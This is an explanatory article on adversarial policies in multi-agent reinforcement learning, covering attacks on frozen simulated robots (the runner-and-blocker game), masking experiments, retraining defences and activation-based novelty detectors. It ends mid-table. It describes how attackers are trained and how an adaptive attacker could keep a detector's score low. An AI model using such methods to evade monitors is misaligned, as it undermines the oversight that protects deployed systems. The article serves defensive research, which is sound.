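# Adversarial opponents and novelty detectors in multi-agent reinforcement learning

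## Background: games between trained agents, and what a novelty detector measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behaviour toward actions that earn more reward. Agents trained this way often share their environment with others, as a driving program shares the road. An attacker who controls one of the other participants can train it to behave in ways that a particular agent handles badly, without touching that agent's sensors or code. The attacking participant's behaviour is an *adversarial policy*, and the agent it targets is the *victim*. Adversarial policies have beaten simulated robots and superhuman Go programs. One natural defence is a *novelty detector*, which compares what is happening with a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the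 two differ too much.

### The runner and the blocker

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced four contests between simulated robots to study how competition produces skill. In one of them, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner has to reach a finish line on the far side, and the blocker has to stop it. The runner gains 1000 points for crossing and loses 1000 for failing. The blocker loses 1000 if the runner crosses, gains 1000 if it stops the runner and is still standing at the end, and gets nothing if it stops the runner but has fallen over.

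The *state* is the full physical situation at one moment. The runner receives only part of this information. Its *observation* is a list of numbers giving its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the relative position and joint angles of the blocker. Its *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, here a small neural network that outputs a probability distribution over commands for the robot's 17 powered joints. Training plays many complete matches, or episodes, and adjusts the network to favor actions that led to higher total rewards. Later rewards count slightly less. With the discount factor of 0.995 per step that Bansal and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 61% of its full value.

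The runner needs an opponent to train against, and the usual method is *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In a game like this one, where the two players have different roles, a runner and a blocker train side by side. Bansal and colleagues found that if each always faced the newest version of the other, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when each faced randomly chosen older versions of the other. The resulting robots trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, according to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which describes a later attack on them.

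Researchers use self-play in the hope of getting close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a runner with an equilibrium policy is guaranteed a minimum average result against any blocker. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that an attacker could not exploit such a victim, but that self-play only approximates an equilibrium and may not converge to one. A runner that beats every past blocker may therefore still lose to a new one. The blockers in this game also had a reason to stay upright, the missing 1000 points, so a well-trained runner had presumably met few opponents that lay down on purpose.

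### Freezing one side of the game

The standard mathematical description of such a contest is a two-player *Markov game*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player and a transition function T(s′ | s, a, b), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s, the opponent plays a and the victim plays b. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the two actions. Each player tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards.

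Learning in such a game is difficult because the other player is usually learning too. A blocking move that worked yesterday may fail today, even though the physics has not changed. An attacker does not have this problem if the victim has stopped learning. Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim's policy is fixed, and that the attacker can play against it without limit but cannot see its weights. They justify the fixed policy by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, which seems fair for most deployed systems, though perhaps not all.

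Write π(b | s) for the probability that the victim plays b in state s. Since π never changes, the attacker can average over the victim's choices:

T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the victim's action b. It depends only on the state and the attacker's own action, which is the form of a one-player learning problem, a *Markov decision process*. The attacker's reward is averaged in the same way.

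For example, suppose that in a certain state the runner steps left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the blocker drops to the left, the runner falls half the time when stepping left and a tenth of the time when stepping right. Dropping left therefore has a 38% chance of felling the runner (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the blocker can treat the runner's behavior as part of the environment's physics.

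Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can now train the attacker. The attacker has to learn by playing because T_π depends on the victim's unknown policy π, so even a perfect copy of the simulator would not be enough to calculate it. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) proves that the reduction also holds when the players see only part of the state. If the victim has memory, the reduction needs one more adjustment, because the memory's contents become part of the state and the attacker cannot observe them. If the victim keeps learning after deployment, the reduction fails because π keeps changing, and T_π changes with it.

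Perfect training would give the attacker the *best response* to this one victim, which may not be a good blocker in general. Real training is imperfect, so an attacker's win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is.

### Altering the inputs, or acting in the world

An attacker can also alter the victim's inputs directly. In an *observation attack*, the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the victim's observation s, so the victim's network receives s + δ. With an adversarial policy, the attacker changes the observation only by acting in the game. Part of the runner's observation describes the blocker's body, and the attacker controls that part by moving the body. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) compares the two threats in these terms.

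They require very different access. For an observation attack, the attacker must be able to reach the victim's observation channel or infer what passes through it, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such access is hard to get outside a laboratory. Gleave gives the example of other drivers, who can influence what a car's camera records but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader's orders appear in everyone's market data, but the trader cannot edit other traders' orders.

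A sensor check can sometimes detect a disturbed input, because the input may describe an impossible scene or contradict the previous moment. An adversarial policy leaves the sensor readings accurate, so the detector has to judge whether a possible, correctly observed situation is unusual.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which change only the observations, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works, for instance by altering gravity. Adversarial policies fit best among the semantic anomalies, even though an adversarial blocker interferes with neither the sensors nor gravity. Averaging over the blocker's actions makes its policy part of the transition function the runner faces, so a new blocker means new dynamics.

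### How a new opponent changes the states

The *state distribution* of a pair of policies describes how often each state occurs when those two policies play each other. For a runner policy π, a blocker policy μ and episodes of H steps, it is

d(s) = (1/H) · Σ_t P(s_t = s | π, μ)

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Both policies appear in it. Keep the runner, replace a blocker that stands with one that lies on the ground, and states with a prone blocker go from rare to common. The runner's half of the state moves as well, because the runner reacts. It may veer or stumble, and the stumbling leads to further states that seldom came up in training. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, see here the main difference from spotting odd images, where someone outside supplies the picture: an acting policy helps to generate its own future inputs.

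A state is *out-of-distribution* to the degree that it is unlikely under the distribution on which the agent or the detector trained. A new opponent may lead to states that never occurred in training. It may also make a few familiar, awkward states more frequent, in which case each state looks normal on its own and only the frequencies are unusual.

### Score, threshold and response

The designer of a novelty detector fits it to records of normal play. The detector then gives each new step t a score z_t, which is larger the less the step resembles those records, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system may then stop, hand control to a person, or fall back on a simpler and safer controller. In an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, a self-driving car might park at the side of the road.

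In a contest, how an agent responds to a novelty alarm can matter more than how good the novelty score is. If a runner stops when the alarm goes off, it does not cross the line, and the blocker wins. An attacker can therefore beat this runner by behaving oddly enough to set off the alarm, without exploiting any weakness in its policy.

A high score also does not mean that the victim is about to fail. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) object to pure novelty detectors because they flag any new situation, including those the policy handles well.

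The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of attacks that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting as one half. For example, if two attacks score 3 and 5 and two normal cases score 1 and 4, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this interpretation.

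*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that no score beats the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of a case under attack by its probability in normal play. This ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. A defender who has seen only normal play cannot compute it, because they don't know the probability of the case under attack. Every practical detector replaces that probability with a guess about what attacks look like.

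The AUC also does not depend on how rare attacks are. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, it will raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones on average, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of the abnormality to the first alarm. For the runner, an alarm is useful only if it comes before the fall. With an adversarial opponent, the start is a little ambiguous because the attacker is in control from the first step. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the earliest step at which the novelty is observable, which seems the sensible choice.

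A detector with a high AUC can still be slow to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of injected fault and no opponent. The detector with the best average AUC, 0.874, took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began (an episode with no alarm counted as 334). The runner-up, with an AUC of 0.839, took 49. The first detector's threshold was the highest score in a held-out sample of normal steps. Its scores rose after a fault but often stayed below that threshold until late in the episode.

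A short average detection delay can also be misleading if the average covers only the failures that the detector caught, as it does in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). A detector can then get a short average by firing immediately on every run, or by detecting very few failures, all of them early.

### From single steps to whole episodes

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per step or per episode. Suppose a detector scores every step and flags 1% of normal steps, and an episode lasts 300 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that a normal episode raises no alarm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. About 95% of normal episodes therefore raise at least one alarm, and the average is three per episode. A runner that stopped at the first alarm would complete only about 5% of normal episodes. To reduce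 the share of normal episodes with an alarm to 5%, the rate per step would have to fall to about 0.017%, or one step in roughly 5,800.

Real steps are not independent. One moment of a robot's run looks much like the next, so false alarms tend to come in bunches and fewer episodes contain any. The true share of episodes with a false alarm is therefore below 95%, but the rate per step is not enough to calculate how far below.

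Researchers in robot monitoring avoid this problem by counting whole episodes. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits a detector with a correct negative only if it raises no alarm during the whole of a successful run. The threshold can also be set by episode, by recording the highest score in each of a set of normal episodes and taking a high quantile of those maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* uses the 90% quantile, so about one normal episode in ten should trigger an alarm. Because each episode contributes a single number, the steps inside it may depend on one another in any way. The episodes must be interchangeable, however, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware or changed conditions weaken the guarantee. Römer and colleagues vary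 the threshold over the course of an episode, since normal scores also vary, and still bound the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode.

Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of statistical methods for detecting changes in a stream of data, treats this trade-off as the central problem of the field. In its opening example, one procedure raises the alarm 60 samples after the change, and an attempt to speed it up produces a false alarm at sample 112. A higher threshold also lets more abnormal behavior go undetected. This matters little when the abnormality is a worn bearing, but it matters a good deal when it is an opponent whose goal may give it reason to stay below the threshold.

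None of these guarantees covers attacks. Calibration determines how often the detector disturbs a runner that faces an ordinary blocker, but not how often it catches an adversarial one. Only experiments can measure that rate, and it may depend on what the attacker knows. The first question is whether detectors catch an attacker trained against the victim alone, unaware of any detector. The harder question is whether they catch an *adaptive attacker*, which also knows the detector. Because a frozen detector is as predictable as a frozen runner, this attacker can subtract the detector's score from its reward and use the same learning algorithm to search for ways to win while keeping that score low.

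## How an opponent makes a trained robot fail

Gleave and colleagues froze the policies of simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, then trained a new opponent against each one. The experiment therefore also tested how robust self-play had made the robots.

### Four games and one training method

All four games run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. You Shall Not Pass is the contest between runner and blocker, and the runner is the victim. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick against another. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed near the goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids compete in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

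Bansal and colleagues had released three sets of trained players for Kick and Defend, three for Sumo Humans and four for Sumo Ants, but only one runner for You Shall Not Pass. The best-known result of the attack comes from that last game, so it concerns a single victim. Gleave and colleagues also changed one sumo rule so that a robot that fell before its opponent touched it lost instead of tying. An adversary could therefore win without contact.

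Each adversary started as a random network and trained for 20 million steps, 1.5% to 3% as many as the victims. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method. After the adversary plays a batch of games, PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

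The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. In You Shall Not Pass, a win earned it the full reward whatever its posture, so it lacked the incentive to stay upright that ordinary blockers had.

### Winning from the ground

The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games against the runner, while the ordinary blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance without any contact. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie also stayed on the ground and beat most of the kickers more often than the ordinary goalies did.

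The adversary can't use this tactic in Sumo Humans, because a robot that falls loses immediately. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Overall, the method clearly improved on ordinary opponents in two of the four games.

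The 86% is also near the top of what this method achieves, because Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random starts and reported the best. That is a reasonable way to measure the threat, since an attacker can also try five times, but a typical run is weaker. When *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* repeated the attack, the adversary won 59.64% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 47.02% in Kick and Defend.

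### Masking the runner's view of the blocker

A blocker that wins without touching the runner presumably does so by affecting what the runner observes. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a *masked* runner. They kept the same policy network but fixed the part of its observation that describes the blocker's position at a value from a typical starting position. The blocker could still physically get in the way, but the runner could not observe where it was.

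| | Ordinary blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal runner | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

The mask hurts the runner against an ordinary blocker, because the runner can no longer dodge, but it turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory against the adversary. The mask changes only the runner's information, not the adversary or the physics, so the adversary's wins must depend on that information. This is good causal evidence, and Gleave and colleagues found a similar trend in the other games.

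The masking experiment has two limits. First, the adversary had trained against a runner that could see and had no chance to adapt to the masked one. A new adversary might well find a way to stop the masked runner physically, as the ordinary blocker already does in 78% of games. Second, the mask replaced a strange input with a familiar one. This removed both the strangeness of the adversary's posture and whatever specific pattern in it disrupted the runner, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the runner fail.

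The table also shows why self-play missed the problem. The adversary is the better blocker against one runner and almost useless against the other, although people tend to assume that a better blocker in a game like this is better against everyone. Self-play works best when players can be ranked that way, because beating recent rivals is then a sign of general progress.

A system could combine the two runners by masking the opponent only when a novelty detector raises an alarm. In principle, the runner would then win 99% of games against the adversary, and its ordinary games would be unaffected. But an attacker who knew about the switch could behave strangely for a moment to trigger the mask and then block normally. If the mask stayed on, the attacker might win about 78% of games, the figure in the table.

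### Unfamiliar opponents that lose

Neural networks often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, so any sufficiently odd opponent might beat these victims. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two untrained opponents, one that sent random commands to its joints and one that sent no commands and went limp. Self-play would have produced few opponents like either. Random play was almost as unusual as the adversary's play, according to a density model of the victim's internal activations, which the next section covers.

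Both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

In Sumo Humans, a limp or flailing humanoid can hardly stay upright and loses when it falls, so its defeats reveal little about how the victim copes with strange observations. You Shall Not Pass is more informative because the blocker can fall without losing. A limp blocker ends up on the ground, just as the adversary does, yet the runner gets past it more than 99% of the time. The adversary's success must therefore come from its particular positions and movements, which training selected because this runner reacts badly to them.

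Kick and Defend is harder to interpret. A goalie wins whenever the ball misses the goal, so some wins may come from kicks that would have missed against any goalie. Or a collapsed goalie may actually disturb the kicker. The win rates fit either explanation, and unfamiliarity alone may account for much of the adversary's success in this game.

Still, the result from You Shall Not Pass is enough to reject the simple explanation that these agents fail because their opponent is unfamiliar. It also raises a problem for novelty detectors, because a detector that flags unusual opponents should flag the limp blocker, and a runner that stopped in response would lose a game it was almost certain to win.

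The control leaves open whether an opponent can do this kind of damage without being unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries no reward for looking normal, which may be part of the reason the winning policies were odd. Later attacks test that question directly by restricting the adversary to near-normal behaviour.

In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, a stronger attack on the same game produced a less bizarre opponent. The attack adds a bonus to the adversary's reward for reaching states that its earlier versions rarely visited, and the bonus shrinks during training. With this bonus, the blocker won 83.91% of games, against 59.64% for a rerun of the original attack. In Kick and Defend, the win rate rose from 47.02% to 56.96%. The rerun produced a blocker that collapsed and lay still. The new blocker moved into the runner's path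 and brought it down, which looks much more like ordinary blocking. The bonus helped only when it also counted the victim's states. When it counted only the blocker's own states, the win rate was about 60%.

So the most effective way to beat this runner may not involve a strange posture. The paper leaves detection to future work, so it doesn't show whether behavior that looks more natural to a person watching a video would also get past a detector.

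### How many numbers the adversary controls

Gleave and colleagues suggested that a victim becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. This is plausible because more numbers allow many more combinations, and self-play covers a smaller share of them. The attack did much better in Sumo Humans, where the adversary's joint positions make up 24 numbers of the victim's observation, than in Sumo Ants, where they make up 15.

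The comparison between humanoids and ants only weakly supports the idea that dimension explains the difference in results, because the two bodies differ in much more than their number of joints. Four legs are more stable than two, and the main failure in Sumo Humans was a victim toppling over during its own tackle, so stability would explain the difference about as well as dimension does. The two games also have different victims with different skills. Playing more matches would not solve this, because there would still be only two body types to compare.

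Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the standard attack in Simple Push, a game in which two agents move on a plane with two landmarks. Only the defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching. The attack failed in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then added a message channel through which each agent shows the other one token per step from a fixed list. The tokens affect neither movement nor score, so an ideal player would ignore them. The attack still failed when the list had fewer than 25 tokens, but it succeeded with 50 or more.

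The bodies and the physics stayed the same here, so the extra inputs must have created the weakness. This is much better evidence than the sumo comparison, but it does not quite isolate the number of dimensions. An adversary can send any token without risk, whereas a humanoid that moves its joints into a confusing position may fall over. How much an adversary can control without risk could matter more than the number of dimensions. Having few dimensions does not guarantee safety either. Czempin and Gleave also found successful adversaries in Laser Tag, a simple grid game without a message channel, although some victims there were hard to beat.

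### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner this way, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. (Their figures for the original runner vary by a percentage point between comparisons.) But a runner fine-tuned only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely fixed this, although the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% against the original runner.

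Gleave and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without contact. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have fixed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason for optimism about larger-scale retraining. It is also a reason to distrust any defence tested only against the old adversary. For instance, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that retraining against a stronger attack makes agents more resistant, but Czempin and Gleave point out that the team did not train a new adversary against the retrained agents.

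Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *PATROL* that when a defender alternates between attack and retraining, the process need not settle down, even in simple games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They instead propose a training method that searches directly for a Nash equilibrium, and prove that it converges in the limit. They tested it in the same four robot games, among others. New adversaries, trained with PPO or with a stronger attack that tries to change the victim's actions as much as possible, did no better on average than the opponent the victim had trained with.

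That is the right standard for an equilibrium policy, but a player can meet it and still lose most of its games. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two policies that Guo and colleagues trained beats the other in 76% of games. The weaker policy is therefore guaranteed only that no attacker will beat it much more often than that. The proof also assumes unlimited training, so the evidence about the actual networks comes from experiments, which cover only a few kinds of attack.

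Czempin and Gleave tried a simpler approach called *population-based training*. They suspected that fine-tuning fails because the victim meets too few kinds of adversary, so they trained each victim against a group of opponents that had started from different random networks. In Laser Tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outplay a victim that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against victims that had trained with 80 opponents.

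This defence makes an attack take more computation but doesn't prevent it. Training 80 opponents as well as the victim multiplies the defender's computation by 81, but only roughly doubles the attacker's. However, the defender has to do this training only once, and may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play, for example by offering the agent only through a service that restricts requests. The defence needed much less computation in Simple Push, where two opponents protected the victim about as well as sixteen, perhaps because the game has few distinct strategies. In Laser Tag, adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, but their results against the self-play victims got worse over the same period. Czempin and Gleave suggest that adversary training is less stable against self-play victims, which would make the later part of the comparison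 hard to interpret.

Related methods show a similar benefit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a newly trained PPO opponent beats a frozen policy. Almost all the policies trained by two-player methods, such as playing against a pool of rivals, were harder to exploit than one trained alone. The policy trained alone is a weak baseline, though, because it has never faced an opponent.

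Another approach is to protect the robot from falling, whatever its opponent does. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first train a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fall, leave the field or collide. The filter overrides actions that would lead to such a failure. The robot then learns to play with the filter in place. In a touchdown game between four-legged robots, this method had the highest win rate and the lowest exploitability of the nine compared. Wu and colleagues also tested it on a real robot against a person.

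Their measure of exploitability is more lenient than the one Gleave and colleagues used, because it uses the strongest opponent already in the comparison instead of training a new one against each victim. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes a perfect filter and an opponent that itself makes only safe moves. The adversarial blocker would violate the second assumption, although in the touchdown game it would lose at once, because falling ends the match.

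### Attackers with more information

The attacks described so far had no access to the victim's internal state. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the adversary this access at every step. They trained adversaries against 20 victims in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. Some adversaries received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well the game was going. Others received the activations of the last layer of the victim's network, either alone or with those outputs.

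All the adversaries with inside information did better than those without it. The ones that saw the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the ordinary adversaries did after 50 million, and they kept improving. A failed black-box attack is therefore weak evidence that a victim is safe, because a better-informed attacker may succeed with a tenth of the training. Casper and colleagues see this mainly as an advantage for developers, who nearly always have access to their own agent's internals and can look for weaknesses before outsiders do. Attackers gain the same advantage if the developers publish the network's weights.

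Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, improve the attacker's reward function. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, the attacker trains briefly with each, and a second language model picks the best one as the basis for the next round. In Sumo Humans, the resulting rewards include a bonus for destabilising the victim and a penalty for the attacker's own tilting, whereas Gleave and colleagues rewarded only the final result. The method also identifies critical states, in which a random action by the victim would do the most harm, and concentrates training there. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks.

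That last stage rewards the attacker for large changes in the victim's predicted actions and penalizes it for large changes in the victim's predicted observations. The attacker is therefore trained to find small changes in what the victim observes that produce large changes in what it does. Jiang and colleagues use this to make the attack efficient, but it could also make the attack harder to detect. Their attacker needs more information than the one in the original attack, since it observes what the victim observes.

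### Attackers outside the contest

An adversary does not have to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the strategy game StarCraft II and a driving simulator to train *neutral* agents, which belong to neither side and have no part in the victim's task. The neutral agents could not see the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded them for signs of the victim's failure, such as damage and delay. A second network estimated this reward at each step from the part of the scene that the neutral agents could see.

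In four StarCraft tasks, victims won at least 95% of their games without the attack and at most 10% with it. On a simulated highway, the success rate of three victim cars fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection, a single car's success rate fell from 72% to 28%.

These effects are large, but their cause is less clear than it was for the runner. A car can disrupt another car's journey by getting in its way, and Peng and colleagues report no masked-victim results alongside these figures that would separate confusion from obstruction. The distinction may not matter much for the victim, but it matters for a detector because slow cars in the wrong lane are common on real roads.

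Retraining had the same drawback here as in the robot games, but it was more severe. On one StarCraft map, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The equilibrium method of Guo and colleagues did better at first. In a battle with one unit on each side, the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of neutral agents and retrained those agents, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%. The method's guarantee covers contests between two players, and a neutral agent counts as a third player.

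## What the victim's observations and activations reveal

A defender can look for signs of an adversarial opponent in the victim's observations, which include the opponent's body, and in its *activations*, the numbers that the units of its policy network produce between observation and action. Masking showed that the runner loses because of what it observes of the blocker, so the observations must contain some trace of the attack. The activations must too, because the network computes its actions from them.

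A novelty detector can use the victim's observations and activations to detect an attack only if they differ from those in normal play. The activations that make a runner swerve also occur in ordinary games, and an opponent could in principle harm the victim just by triggering them at the wrong moment.

### A density model of the activations

To find out how unusual the activations are, Gleave and colleagues recorded them for 20,000 steps of play against each of several opponents. The feed-forward layers of the policy network give two lists of 64 numbers, so each step yields 128 activations. (The victims in Kick and Defend and in Sumo also have a recurrent memory, which these numbers leave out.) They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to play against one normal opponent. Such a model describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds, 20 in this case. The probability density of an activation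 vector h is

p(h) = Σ_k w_k · N(h; m_k, C_k)

where N is the bell-shaped normal density, m_k is the centre of cloud k, the matrix C_k describes its spread in every direction, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The log-likelihood, log p(h), is low for unusual activations, so its negative, z = −log p(h), can serve as a novelty score.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose that one unit's activation averages 0 while the goalie stands and 4 while it dives, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The goalie spends half its time doing each. An activation of 0.5 then has a density of 0.176, which gives a score of 1.7. An activation of 2, midway between the two means, scores 2.9, and an activation of 8 scores 9.6.

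The value 2 is the average of the normal activations, yet it scores as less normal than 0.5 because the unit seldom takes it. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a simpler method to detect compromised members of a team of language-model agents. It averages the activations from known-normal runs and measures each agent's distance from that average. In the goalie example, this method would rate 2 as the most normal value possible.

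The simpler method needs far less data because an average of 128 activations is only 128 numbers, whereas a mixture of 20 Gaussians with unrestricted covariances has about 168,000 parameters. Gleave and colleagues fitted the mixture to 20,000 timesteps, and neighbouring timesteps are much alike. To guard against overfitting, they compared models with 5 to 80 Gaussians, partly by how well each predicted held-out play, and 20 Gaussians did best for most victims.

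The victim's activations were least likely against the adversaries, and only slightly more likely against an opponent that took random actions. Except in Sumo Humans, activations against normal opponents not used to fit the model were almost as likely as those from held-out play against the opponent used to fit it. Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation, found much the same gap between normal and adversarial opponents.

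This is consistent with Gleave's description of adversarial observations as belonging to naturally occurring data. The description means only that the observations are physically possible, and they can still be rare.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave guessed at why the activations are so unusual. A kicker may learn to step away from the side that the goalie is facing, which normally helps. A goalie that twists its body into an extreme position could exaggerate this cue until the kicker overreacts and loses its balance. If so, the unusual activations are part of how the attack works, and an attacker would find them hard to avoid. But unusual activations alone do not defeat a victim, since a random opponent in You Shall Not Pass also causes them and is harmless.

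Gleave and colleagues suggested that a density model could detect attacks and switch the victim to a more conservative policy. They did not build such a detector, and they reported average log-likelihoods rather than a false-alarm rate or an AUC. With 20,000 steps, two averages can differ clearly even if many individual steps look the same.

### Ordinary opponents that look abnormal

In Sumo Humans, the two normal opponents that the model had not seen, both competent wrestlers trained by self-play, produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's. A detector fitted to the first wrestler, with a threshold that caught the random opponent, would presumably also flag the other two. Placing the threshold between the random opponent and the adversary would not help much, because the gap between them is small.

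This is likely because sumo allows several styles of play. Gleave told Filan that the wrestlers had quite different win rates against one another, so they probably weren't interchangeable. Filan suggested that one might specialise in pushing and another in tipping.

This is a serious problem for calibration. A defender can hold out some games against the first wrestler and choose a threshold that flags 1% of them, but that rate applies only to that wrestler. The whole-episode guarantees described earlier require new episodes to be interchangeable with the calibration episodes, and a new opponent breaks this condition even if it is harmless. Nobody can check how much this matters in You Shall Not Pass with the released robots, because Bansal and colleagues released only one trained pair for that game.

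Fitting the model to many normal opponents can reduce false alarms, but it can also hide attacks. Suppose that one wrestler produces activations around 0, another produces activations around 6, and an attack produces an activation of 5, with a standard deviation of 1 for each wrestler. A model fitted only to the first wrestler gives the attack a score of 13.4 and the second wrestler's typical activation a higher score of 18.9. A model fitted equally to both wrestlers lowers the second wrestler's score to 1.6, which removes the false alarm, but it also lowers the attack's score to 2.1.

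### Classifying an opponent from one step or many

In *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023) trained classifiers on labelled games to distinguish adversarial opponents from ordinary ones. Three kickers from Bansal and colleagues each played 500 games of Kick and Defend against each of three ordinary goalies and each of the three adversarial goalies trained by Gleave and colleagues, giving 4,500 episodes per class. At every step, the team recorded the kicker's 128 activations and its observation, a list of 384 numbers.

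They first tried to classify single steps from the activations. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 71% of the time on test data but 99.9% of the time on its training data, so it had mostly memorised the examples. Two other standard methods reached about 64% and 65%, and a fourth reached 57%.

These results are weaker than they look. Adversarial games lasted an average of 296 steps and ordinary games 184, so about 62% of all steps came from adversarial games. Unless the team balanced the data, which the paper does not mention, labelling every step "adversarial" would have been right about 62% of the time. The random forest also labelled many ordinary steps as adversarial, which is expected with unbalanced data.

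Whole sequences worked much better. The team trained a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. It classified 98.0% of test episodes correctly from activations and 98.4% from observations. Differences in game length may have helped a little.

A kicker needs to know whether its opponent is adversarial before the game ends, so the team also ran the LSTM during play. After every step, the LSTM produced a score between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (ordinary), and the system averaged the last 35 scores. With activations, the system classified the opponent as adversarial if the average fell below 0.05 and as ordinary if it rose above 0.8. It classified 244 of 250 test games correctly and one wrongly, and reached no decision in the other five, three of which lasted fewer than 40 steps. On average, it recognised adversaries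 36% of the way through the game from activations and 30% of the way through from observations.

The team seems to have chosen the 0.8 threshold by comparing results on the same 250 games, which makes the live accuracy somewhat optimistic. A better test came when they built the classifier into the kickers and played new games, again 4,500 per class, with adjusted thresholds:

| Input to classifier | Goalie | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
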